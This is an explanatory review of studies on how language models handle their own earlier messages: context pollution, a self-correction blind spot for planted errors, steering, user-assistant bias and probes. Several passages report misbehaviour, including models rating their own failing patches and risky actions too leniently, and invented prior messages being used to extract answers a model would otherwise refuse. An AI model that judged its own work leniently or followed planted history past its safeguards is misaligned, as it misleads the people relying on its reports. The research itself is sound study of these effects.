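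Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for cases where something in an earlier reply spoils a later one. In their lead example, GPT-5.2 had written a function for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions. The function used the Jaccard distance, a measure suited to yes-or-no data. When the user asked for t-SNE, another plotting method of this kind, the model's new code kept the Jaccard distance. Without the earlier code in its context, GPT-5.2 left it out, and the judge scored this version 8 out of 10 and the version that kept it 3.

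The researchers call the carried-over setting a bug, but the t-SNE function in scikit-learn, the library used here, does accept the Jaccard distance. The example therefore clearly shows copying, but not that the copying did harm. In a more convincing case, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, then put both into the abstract of a different essay, although the user's text mentioned neither. Without the earlier reply, the model avoided the error.

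To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies, and it flagged 104 (14.3%). In nearly all the flagged cases, they then replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length, and Haiku no longer flagged any of them. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, not their length. This result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. The control by Li and colleagues is stronger because it measures whether the final answers improved.

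### Predicting when to leave the replies out

If earlier replies help in some conversations and hurt in others, a system could decide each time whether to include them. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this for GPT-5.2. Its inputs include the length of the conversation, the type of request, and numerical summaries of the current message and the history. From these it estimates P, the probability that the judge would prefer the answer written with the full history. The system then calculates

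S = P − λ · (l / l̄)

where l is the length of the earlier replies, l̄ is their average length across the data, and λ sets how much weight to give to cost. It keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise leaves them out.

With this filter, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens, so the filter saved a modest number of tokens but didn't improve the answers. The classifier was also a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of a possible 1, and none of its inputs was statistically significant on its own. These results, together with the finding that position hardly matters, suggest that nobody yet has a good way to predict which replies a model would be better off without.

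### What the user would have said instead

These experiments mostly keep the user's messages fixed, even though users wrote them in response to the text that the researchers remove. Suppose the user answers "Yes, 2 every 15 minutes" when the model asks whether any of Jay's snowballs melt. After the edit, "Acknowledged" replaces the question, and the answer no longer makes clear what happens every 15 minutes. The simulated user in split conversations words its messages to fit the model's last reply, so missing questions may explain some of the 14.7% of successes that the edit turned into failures. In a third of the later messages in the real chat logs, users referred back to something without saying concretely what to change, as in "The second one is wrong".

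The placeholder can also influence the model. If the assistant says only "Acknowledged" throughout the history, a model might continue that pattern. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that the placeholders stood for replies it had already given. When they filled the history with random text, GPT-5.2 once apologised, saying "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", as if it had written the text itself.

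Finally, a replay keeps the user's messages the same even when the user might have responded differently to a changed reply. A user who got only "Acknowledged" would probably complain. One who got a question instead of a premature answer might supply the missing fact sooner, and one who noticed a mistake might correct it or give up. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the user messages they recorded. Their method can show that the text of an earlier reply changes the model's next answer. Researchers would have to make models wait before answering, and let the user respond, to find out whether waiting improves their performance, as Laban and colleagues suspect.

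## The same error under the assistant label and under the user label

Deleting an assistant message removes its content, so it can't show whether the model would treat the same words differently if they came from someone else. Tsui tested this by planting identical mistakes once in the model's own message and once in the user's. The benchmark, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, contains just over 2,000 mistakes, nearly all in arithmetic and mathematics.

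### "1 + 1 = 3" in two places

In the simplest example, the mistake is that 1 + 1 makes 3.

| | Mistake in the model's message | Mistake in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the user label | What is the answer of 1+1? | What is the answer of 1+1? The answer is 3. |
| Text planted with the assistant label | The answer is 3. | None |
| What the model adds | Only the marker that ends the message | A correction that begins "I'm afraid that's not correct" |

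When the mistake is in the model's message, that message is a prefill, so the model could continue it with "No, it's 2". In this example, the model ends the message instead. Neither prompt asks the model to check anything.

The mistakes come in three sets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 questions as easy as this one. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 put an error into one step of each correct solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the altered reasoning led to a wrong answer.

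PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems, each with a wrong solution that a language model wrote on its own. One problem asks in how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party stays together. The model treats each five-member party as if it sat in its own circle, counts 60 orders for each instead of 120, and gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

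### Calculating the blind spot

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's message) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Both probabilities are the share of problems the model ends up answering correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC problems correctly when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own message. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, meaning that its success rate was 97% lower when the error was in its own message.

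A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects the error equally often in its own message and in the user's, and a negative value means that it corrects the error more often in its own. If a model never corrects the user's errors, the blind spot is defined as 0.

A model that can't solve a problem will fail wherever the error is, and dividing by the accuracy on user errors is a way to remove that effect. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 0.89 and DeepSeek-V3 one of 0.39, although moving the error lowered Llama's accuracy by only 16 points and DeepSeek's by 30.

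### Results for 14 models

Across 14 open models without reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows results for PRM800K-SC, the most realistic set, with accuracy in percent. Each blind spot is calculated from the two accuracies before it. The last column gives accuracy when "Wait" follows the error in the model's message.

| Model | Error in user's message | Error in model's message | Blind spot | Error in model's message, then "Wait" |
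|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 0.39 | 77.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 0.36 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 0.32 | 46.0 |
| phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.2 | 0.87 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 0.89 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 19.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 0.68 | 50.4 |

On this set, the models failed on 38% of the problems even when the error was the user's, although the paper's abstract describes them as successfully correcting errors from outside. The gap between the two conditions is still large for nearly every model.

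Some models rarely corrected their own errors. Qwen3-32B fixed 0.4% of the trivial SCLI5 errors in its own message, while Llama-4-Scout fixed 97.6%. Both models can compute 1 + 1, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

The results hold up under several checks. Tsui always took the most likely next token, but sampling with some randomness gave similar accuracies. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and it agreed with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 95% of a sample of 238. The normal limit of 1,024 tokens might have cut some corrections short, but raising it to 4,096 made little difference when the error was in the model's own message. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on errors in its own message rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%, while its accuracy on user errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, which widened the blind spot.

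Models were much worse at correcting themselves when the planted text already contained a final answer. That fits the snowballing Zhang and colleagues found after a premature "yes" or "no". It also fits the simpler explanation that a message with a final answer looks finished.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have small or negative blind spots. Qwen3 provides some of the best evidence because the same weights can run with or without reasoning, and only the chat template changes. The table shows accuracy in percent when the error is in the model's own message, averaged over the three sets. The phi-4 and DeepSeek rows compare a model with a separately trained reasoning version.

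| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, with "Wait" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Adding one word brought five of the six models within 3 points of their reasoning versions, so these five evidently had most of the ability to correct the errors but rarely used it.

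Reasoning can close the gap between the two labels and still leave many errors uncorrected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, has a blind spot of only 0.005 on PRM800K-SC. It got 49.1% of the problems right when the error was the user's and 48.9% when the error was its own, so it failed on about half of them either way. Liao and colleagues likewise found that small reasoning models were much less accurate when given planted solutions with a wrong answer than when given the same solutions unaltered.

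### Correction words in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a chat model usually leave out the mistakes they made along the way, and people who compare answers tend to prefer polished ones. Such data therefore contains few examples of an assistant saying something wrong and then taking it back. Data written by other models has the same gap if those models were trained on human examples.

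Tsui counted eight words and phrases that often introduce a correction, including "Wait", "But", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In collections of ordinary training answers, including OpenAssistant, which was written entirely by people, only about 5–10% of the answers contained any of them. In two collections of reasoning-model output, they appeared 30 times in the typical Mixture-of-Thoughts answer and 170 times in the typical OpenThoughts3 answer.

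Those counts exaggerate the contrast. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which leaves more room for such words, and "but" and "however" often have nothing to do with correcting a mistake. One small collection of reasoning output, s1K-1.1, is also an exception, since at least half of its answers contain none of these words.

Reasoning models could instead learn to correct themselves through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The model tries many solutions to each problem, and a solution that goes wrong but recovers and reaches the right answer still earns the reward, so training also makes the recovery more likely. The output of some reasoning models fits this account. When QwQ-32B successfully corrected a GSM8K-SC error in its own message, its first word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. The evidence from other models is less clear. Qwen3-32B's most common first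 word on the same set was "The".

### Training on 5,306 examples

A link between correction words and self-correction could have other causes, so Tsui also changed the training data directly. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After two passes through the examples, the average blind spot was 76% smaller.

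| Set | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy on own errors before | Accuracy on own errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.97 | 0.35 | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.89 | 0.21 | 2.0% | 23.2% |

The blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on these errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which lowers the denominator of the blind spot measure. But the main reason is that its accuracy on its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

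More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model can't have learned much from them that would help it solve the test problems. It seems to have learned a general habit, but it is less certain what that habit is, because a reasoning model's text contains examples of both correcting mistakes and continuing to write instead of stopping. Tsui ran a comparison using only the finished solutions and concludes that error correction explains much of the effect. The comparison doesn't fully isolate error correction, because the finished solutions often go through multiple-choice options and reject the wrong ones, which is much like making and correcting a mistake.

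Larger training runs gave similar results. Two DeepSeek models built on Llama and trained on 600,000 examples of reasoning had blind spots 84% smaller on average than those of the corresponding Llama models. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, was slightly better at correcting errors in its own message than in the user's on two of the three sets.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a more mathematical explanation, treating the blind spot as a property of how an error spreads through the attention computations from one step to the next. It describes this spread with a product of matrices. Those matrices depend on weights the model learned in training, so both explanations can be true.

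### What "Wait" does

The models wrote 180% more correction words on GSM8K-SC, and 74% more on PRM800K-SC, when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own. Tsui therefore tried adding one such word, "Wait", straight after the planted error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Other correction words also helped, though "But" and "However" worked less well, perhaps because they can introduce a contrast without any rethinking.

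The effect was smaller on the most realistic errors. Judging by the accuracies for the 14 models on PRM800K-SC, the average blind spot fell by roughly three-quarters, from 68% to about 17%. Mistral-Small-24B and phi-4 still corrected only about half as many errors in their own messages as in the user's, but Llama-3.3-70B did better with "Wait" after its own error (46.0%) than with the error in the user's message (35.9%).

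That last result suggests that "Wait" may do more than undo the effect of the label. It prompts the model to keep working, which could help with any hard problem, whoever made the mistake. One could test this by also starting the model's reply to the user's error with "Wait". If accuracy rose as much there, the word would be a general aid rather than a specific fix for the blind spot.

"Wait" also makes it hard for the model to stop, because a message that reads "The answer is 3. Wait" is incomplete. Comparing "Wait" with a word such as "Also", which leaves the message unfinished but doesn't hint at a mistake, would show how much of the benefit comes from this effect alone.

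Every problem in the benchmark contains a mistake, so a model that always changed its answer would lose nothing. In ordinary use, most answers to easy questions are right, and adding "Wait" could make some of them wrong by casting doubt on them. The gains from adding "Wait" therefore don't show that developers should add it to every answer.

### Steering between the two roles

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of a model updates a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Tsui compared these numbers when the error was in the model's message with those when it was in the user's, and derived a direction, *d*, that points from "user" to "assistant". Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction.

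The next step was to move the model's state along this direction while it processed an error in its own message:

h′ = h − |α| · d

Here h is the original state at layer 13, h′ is the altered state, and |α| is the strength of the change. Subtracting *d* makes the state more like the one the model has when the user made the error, even though the input stays the same.

As the strength rose from 1 to 3, both models corrected more errors. A random direction of the same length generally had little effect, and moving the state the opposite way generally left accuracy the same or lower. The real direction beat the random one by a statistically significant margin in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the blind spot was only 18% to begin with, so there was little to gain. Tsui calculated the direction from GSM8K-SC alone, but it also worked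 on the other sets, so it isn't tied to one kind of problem.

At a higher strength of 5, Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 dropped from 48.6% to 27.3%, and some of the control directions started to have effects too. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant message before correcting the error. Tsui compares this to the model responding to its earlier text as if a user had written it. But the marker also starts a new message, so the direction may partly represent that the current message is over and a reply is due.

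"Wait" appears to work through a different mechanism from steering. It greatly improved accuracy in both Llama and Qwen but barely moved their states along the role direction. On the scale used for steering strength, Tsui measured an average shift of −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen, compared with the 1 to 3 used for steering. Tsui suggests that the mechanism comes from pretraining, in which a word like "Wait" often precedes a change of mind, but this is still a guess. The measurement covers one direction at one layer, so it rules out a large shift there but doesn't show what "Wait" does instead.

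Steering shows that changing a model's internal state can lead it to correct an error, but this doesn't mean that we can predict from the internal state whether it will. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) relabelled a model's claims as someone else's and found that a classifier trained on the final layer could not predict which errors the model would correct.

### What changes along with the label

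The planted words are the same in both conditions, but the label and the model's position in the conversation both differ. When the error is in the user's message, that message has ended and the model starts a new reply, whereas when the error is in the model's own message, the model is partway through an answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whether the message is finished.

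When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can easily ignore the user's working and solve the problem from the beginning. Because only the final answer is scored, this counts as a correction even if the model never identified the mistake. To correct a mistake partway through its own solution, the model would have to stop and go back, an extra step that rarely appears in its training data.

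The model may also just end the message. Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B often added nothing, which Tsui takes as a sign that they were unaware of the error. However, the end marker is the natural next token after "The answer is 3." whether or not the model could tell that the answer is wrong. Longer solutions can look complete too, such as the planted text about the committee, which ends with the total of 7,200 seatings.

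Putting the error in an earlier, finished assistant message would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the message boundary. Nam and colleagues came close to running this test, and they found the opposite effect. One wrong answer from the user lowered the accuracy of all three small open models more than one wrong answer in an earlier assistant message did.

The two studies differ in other ways. In Nam and colleagues' study, the user said "I think the correct answer is", which invites the model to agree, and many of the questions were hard. Even so, that study's results are a strong reason to doubt that models are generally more likely to accept text when it has the assistant label. The blind spot Tsui found seems to depend heavily on the model being partway through a message.

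### Natural errors

Planted errors also make the blind spot look more important in practice than it probably is. With natural errors, Tsui could demonstrate the blind spot in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. Natural errors occur mostly on hard problems, where a model may be unable to find the mistake under either label. The 64.5% average therefore doesn't measure how many everyday mistakes a model would fix if a user presented them as the user's own.

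## Whether models treat their earlier messages as commitments

The evidence is mixed on whether language models defend their earlier messages the way people often defend positions they have taken in public. If they do, a model should stick to a mistake under the assistant label even if someone else wrote it, because it counts as the model's own statement. Tsui found that models correct a user's mistake more often than one in their own unfinished message, which seems to support this explanation. But in Nam and colleagues' tests, a user's wrong suggestion often did as much damage as planted assistant answers, although the planted answers reversed more of the models' opinions.

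Three other explanations don't require a model to treat any text as its own. The model may copy whatever is in the context. It may infer from earlier assistant messages what kind of author is writing, and continue as that author would. Or training may have taught it to respond to incoming messages but rarely to criticise what it has already written. The table shows what should happen under each explanation if a false claim appears in a user message instead of an assistant message.

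| Explanation | Effect of moving the claim to the user's side | Does it matter who really wrote the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model drops the claim more easily | Yes, if the model can tell |
| Copying | Little change | No |
| Inference about the author | The claim has less influence, because the user won't be writing the next message | Yes, if the style suggests a different author |
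| Training to answer incoming messages | The model responds to the claim directly, by rejecting or accepting it | No |

Authors usually stand by what they have written, so a model that merely predicts what such an author would write next will look committed to its earlier messages. This makes it hard to tell whether the model treats those messages as commitments or as evidence about their author.

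### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Psychologists study commitment by having people write an essay for a view they don't hold. Many then move towards that view, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and answer four questions about Putin from its broad knowledge.

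In 900 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings moved strongly towards the view expressed in the essay it had written. When the prompt required a favourable essay, the ratings were 0.95 standard deviations higher than after the statistics essay. The difference rose to 1.24 when the prompt gave the model a free choice but added that a favourable essay would be more useful. Unfavourable essays lowered the ratings by 0.81 when they were required and by 1.09 when the model was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that having the essay in the context could explain the basic shift. But choice made the shift about a third larger in each direction, and they argue that this increase points to something that functions like a human sense of self.

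The same extra effect would also appear if the model were inferring the author's opinion. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin reveals more about their own opinion than someone who is ordered to, so a model that predicts how the volunteer would continue should give higher ratings, even if it has no sense of self.

The basic shift is also in dispute. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the essay changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. That would be evidence for a general effect of context. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) responds that new data invalidate this claim.

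### Showing a model the same false claim again

A model's opinion of Putin has no correct value, so these experiments can't show whether a model holds on to a claim it could recognise as false. Chen and colleagues used arithmetic and logic puzzles instead in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only tasks where the model had not corrected the error by then, 30 for each combination of model and subject. Then they told the model to check its reasoning, and to name and correct any wrong result before giving its answer.

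In the comparison conditions, the same claim appeared a second time just before the audit instruction, as a user message, the output of a calculator tool, or a memory entry in a system message. Qwen2.5-72B judged every model's responses, including its own, and counted a correction only if the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows the correction rates in percent.

| Model and subject | No second copy | User message | Calculator output | Memory entry |
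|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one placement produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain in each of those 10 was between 23 and 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already corrected most of the errors without a second copy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the researchers tested separately on fewer tasks, named the error every time, regardless of where it appeared.

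A second copy of the claim might help just by drawing attention to it. To check this, the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, in the same position just before the audit. Explicit corrections rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. A tendency to copy earlier text can't explain this difference alone, because it should make the model more likely to repeat a false claim wherever the extra copy appears.

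Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 47 points to the role label, but their other results suggest that wording matters at least as much. The tags around the memory entry contained the word "memory", and when the researchers replaced that word with the nonsense string "xqzy" but kept the system label, the rate fell to 30%. Plain square brackets around the claim, with no new role, gave 33%, and a neutral tag gave 40%, close to the 43% for a user message. Separating the claim from the reasoning evidently helps somewhat, and for this model, presenting it as a retrieved memory helps much more.

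### Silent corrections

The models usually did not carry the false result through to their final answers, even when they failed to mention the error. A model committed to its earlier claim would have done so. When the claim appeared only once, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right final answer in 77% of the arithmetic tasks and Llama-3.3-70B in 70%, although they named the error in only 17% and 0%. Usually they had recalculated without saying so. Showing the claim again changed final accuracy by between −13 and +17 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

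Chen and colleagues attribute the silence to training, which gives chat models a lot of practice at responding to what users, tools and system messages contain, but little at treating a sentence in their own reasoning as something to answer. Explicit corrections fell from 17% to 3% when Qwen2.5-72B was told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors. Such a warning leaves the model to find the error among all its earlier steps, whereas a message containing the claim gives it something specific to reject.

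Another of their tests seems to support the idea that models treat their earlier messages as commitments. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning 83% of the time. It adopted the same claim at most 3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory, about as often as it gave that wrong answer with no planted claim. However, a false step inside a calculation feeds into the later steps, while a message from outside can be irrelevant to them, so the conditions differ in more than the claim's labelled source.

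The 83% is also hard to reconcile with the 77% of correct final answers above. Differences in the prompts and in how the researchers selected the tasks may explain the gap. The model's resistance to outside claims was also easy to weaken. Adding a one-sentence instruction to trust the memory entry without checking raised adoption from 3% to 70%.

None of the correction tests changed only the claim's label, because the original claim stayed in the model's reasoning while a copy appeared elsewhere. Each setting also had only 30 tasks, so a single task changes the score by more than 3 percentage points. The large gains are convincing, but the ranking of user messages, tools and memory entries is much less certain.

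### When the user and the assistant disagree

A cleaner way to compare the user and assistant labels is to give each side a different claim and see which one the model repeats. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with 52 models in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*. In a typical conversation, the user says the chair is green, the assistant says it is yellow, and the user then asks what colour it is. In others, they assign numbers to letters. Each side makes its claim last equally often, so a model that always repeats the latest value will agree with each side half the time.

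The researchers count how many answers match each side and calculate

bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

A score of 1 means the model always follows the user, and −1 means it always follows the assistant. If models treated statements labelled as the assistant's as binding, scores should be negative. GPT-4o scored 0.78, averaged over colours and numbers, and the lowest score among the 26 commercial models was about −0.15.

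The table gives the share of answers that match each side, in percent. Some answers match neither.

| Model | Numbers: user | Numbers: assistant | Colours: user | Colours: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before chat training | 36.7 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat version | 76.0 | 23.2 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-8B | 36.6 | 31.0 | 59.8 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 12.8 | 93.0 | 6.8 |
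| Claude Opus 4 | 47.0 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 85.4 | 14.6 |

Most chat models without reasoning sided with the user, whereas pretrained and reasoning models were closer to neutral. But averages can obscure a model's preferences on particular topics. GPT-5, for example, leaned slightly towards the assistant on numbers and strongly towards the user on colours.

Siding with the user can be sensible. Nothing outside the conversation shows what colour the chair is, and the user might be describing a chair in their own home, while the assistant has no apparent source for contradicting them. The bias also appeared when the researchers rewrote the number conversations as everyday statements, such as how many paperclips are in a jar, but there too the user could have counted them.

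### Training that moves the balance

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B further on several kinds of data to find out where the preference for the user comes from. Both models followed the user more after direct preference optimization on answers ranked by people or other models, and less after training to imitate worked solutions to science and mathematics problems. A method designed to stop models from agreeing with users' opinions had only a small effect.

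Reasoning does not seem to make models switch from favouring the user's statements to favouring the assistant's. The researchers read 100 chains of reasoning from each of two models. The model looked for the latest value, whoever had stated it, in 88 chains from QwQ-32B and 65 from the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-8B, sometimes after searching for a hidden pattern in the numbers. Only 2 of QwQ's chains explicitly favoured the assistant's statements and none favoured the user's, compared with 7 and 9 of the other model's.

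The researchers could also shift the bias in either direction with a few hundred steps of preference training on these artificial conversations. Training on colours changed behaviour on numbers, and vice versa. The change carried over to longer debates about philosophy and public policy, while scores on mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. Developers can therefore adjust how much weight a model gives its own side of a conversation, at least in the small open models tested.

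### Checking a claim or taking someone's word

Models in the audit experiment were more likely to reject a claim when a user repeated it, yet most chat models in the disagreement experiment preferred the user's claim to the assistant's. Differences between the tasks explain much of this apparent contradiction. The audit instruction asked models to look for mistakes in claims they could check themselves, such as the value of 5 × 16 or the order of items in a logic puzzle. In the disagreement experiment, the user asked only for an answer, and the question was about something the model couldn't work out, such as the colour of a chair it had only read about.

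Both results fit a model that training has made more responsive to the user's messages than to its own earlier ones. Such a model would often correct a user's claim if it can check it and accept the claim if it can't. Questions that are difficult for the model but that it could in principle answer fall between these two cases, which may be why a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy so much in Nam and colleagues' tests.

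This account makes a prediction that neither study tested directly. With the same model and wording, moving a false claim from the model's message to the user's should make the model reject it more often on easy questions and accept it more often on questions the model can't answer. If the model is copying, the move should make little difference on either kind of question. If it treats its earlier messages as commitments, it should drop the claim more easily on both kinds once the claim is the user's.

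### Text that the model really wrote

The assistant statements in these experiments were invented, and a model might treat its own output differently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models to rate software patches. In one condition, a user presented the patch in a new conversation, and in another, the user asked the model to rate a patch from an earlier assistant message.

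When GPT-5 rated its own patches in new conversations, its ratings almost perfectly separated those that passed the software's tests from those that failed, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the patches were in an earlier assistant message, the score fell to 0.92, mainly because GPT-5 rated its failing patches too highly. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 even when they were in an assistant message. The two raters may differ for reasons other than who wrote the patches, but tests with many pairs of models gave a similar result, and models generally rated their own work most leniently.

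Just telling a model that it had written a patch had very little effect on how risky it rated the patch. When insecure patches appeared in a user message, average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 between messages that attributed the patches to the model, to another model or to nobody.

These results are the best evidence here for something like commitment, but the effect depends on the text being the model's own and appearing in its own turns. Invented text often had little or no such effect. Exceptions included 200 invented computer-task scenarios, some with scam emails or pop-ups, in which models often rated a risky action as safer when it was presented as their own.

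A model could also show the same pattern because it infers what the author believes. Someone who submits a patch normally believes that it works, so a model continuing as that person should rate it highly. A patch in an unfamiliar style is weaker evidence of what this author believes. Under either explanation, experiments with planted errors may underestimate how leniently a model judges its own mistakes.

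Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write a word that appears in their own turn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but put a random word in place of the answer. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then reran the test and added the pattern of internal activity associated with the random word while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern only after the answer had no similar effect. Whether the model accepts a word as its own therefore depends partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on whose turn the word appears in. The test covered 50 pairs of sentences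 and words, and it doesn't show whether disowning a word changes how a model reasons afterwards.

### Why invented messages still carry weight

If invented messages influence a model because it takes them for its own, they should lose that influence once the model recognises that it didn't write them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with everyday preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted an assistant message arguing for the option the model had not chosen, followed by a user message asking for one final answer.

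Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the planted preference about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its messages, it reported the insertion in only about 9% of cases. It never reported one when the history was genuine. When it returned to its usual preference, it still described the planted message as its own in most cases.

How well models recognised planted text had little to do with whether they resisted it. The correlation between the two was 0.08 across models and types of planted text, including unfinished answers and reasoning. Claude models became much better at recognising the text when another model had reworded it, but the rewording had little or no consistent effect on whether they went along with it. Whether models resisted depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their usual preferences.

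This counts against the idea that invented text influences models because they mistake it for their own. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the researchers asked who wrote the text only after the model had given its final answer. When they warned models beforehand that someone might have inserted text, the models recognised and resisted it more often, so recognition may help if it comes early enough. Models rarely mention inserted text unless asked about it, and almost none of the replies did so when the researchers had replaced an assistant message and simply asked the model to continue.

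Models also judge authorship by clues that have little to do with who wrote something. Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim a record of software work as their own if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its judgments.

An invented message can therefore influence a model even if the model doesn't treat it as a commitment. The message gives the model words to copy and evidence about the author whose text it is continuing, and it appears in a position where the model has had little training in raising objections. People can misuse invented history to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, which is one reason developers train models to break from text that is out of character for them.

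## What models represent internally while continuing from a wrong answer

When a model has written "91 is prime" and goes on to count 91 among the primes, its activations may contain nothing that marks the statement as false. They may also mark it as false without affecting what the model writes. Or the model may correct the error without saying so.

Silent corrections are visible in the final answer, but when an error remains, the text can be the same whether the model failed to detect the error or detected it and didn't use that information. Tests in a fresh context can't distinguish these cases either. GPT-4 rejected its own false factors in a new session, so it could judge them when asked, but this doesn't show that it did so while writing them. Researchers have therefore examined the activations directly.

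### How to train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of some text from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h, for each statement. The simplest probe, a linear one, computes

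p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network as a probe to tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as chemical elements and cities. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the topic. At the best layer, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. OPT-6.7b was right only 54% of the time when asked to judge the statements itself, with a few examples in the prompt.

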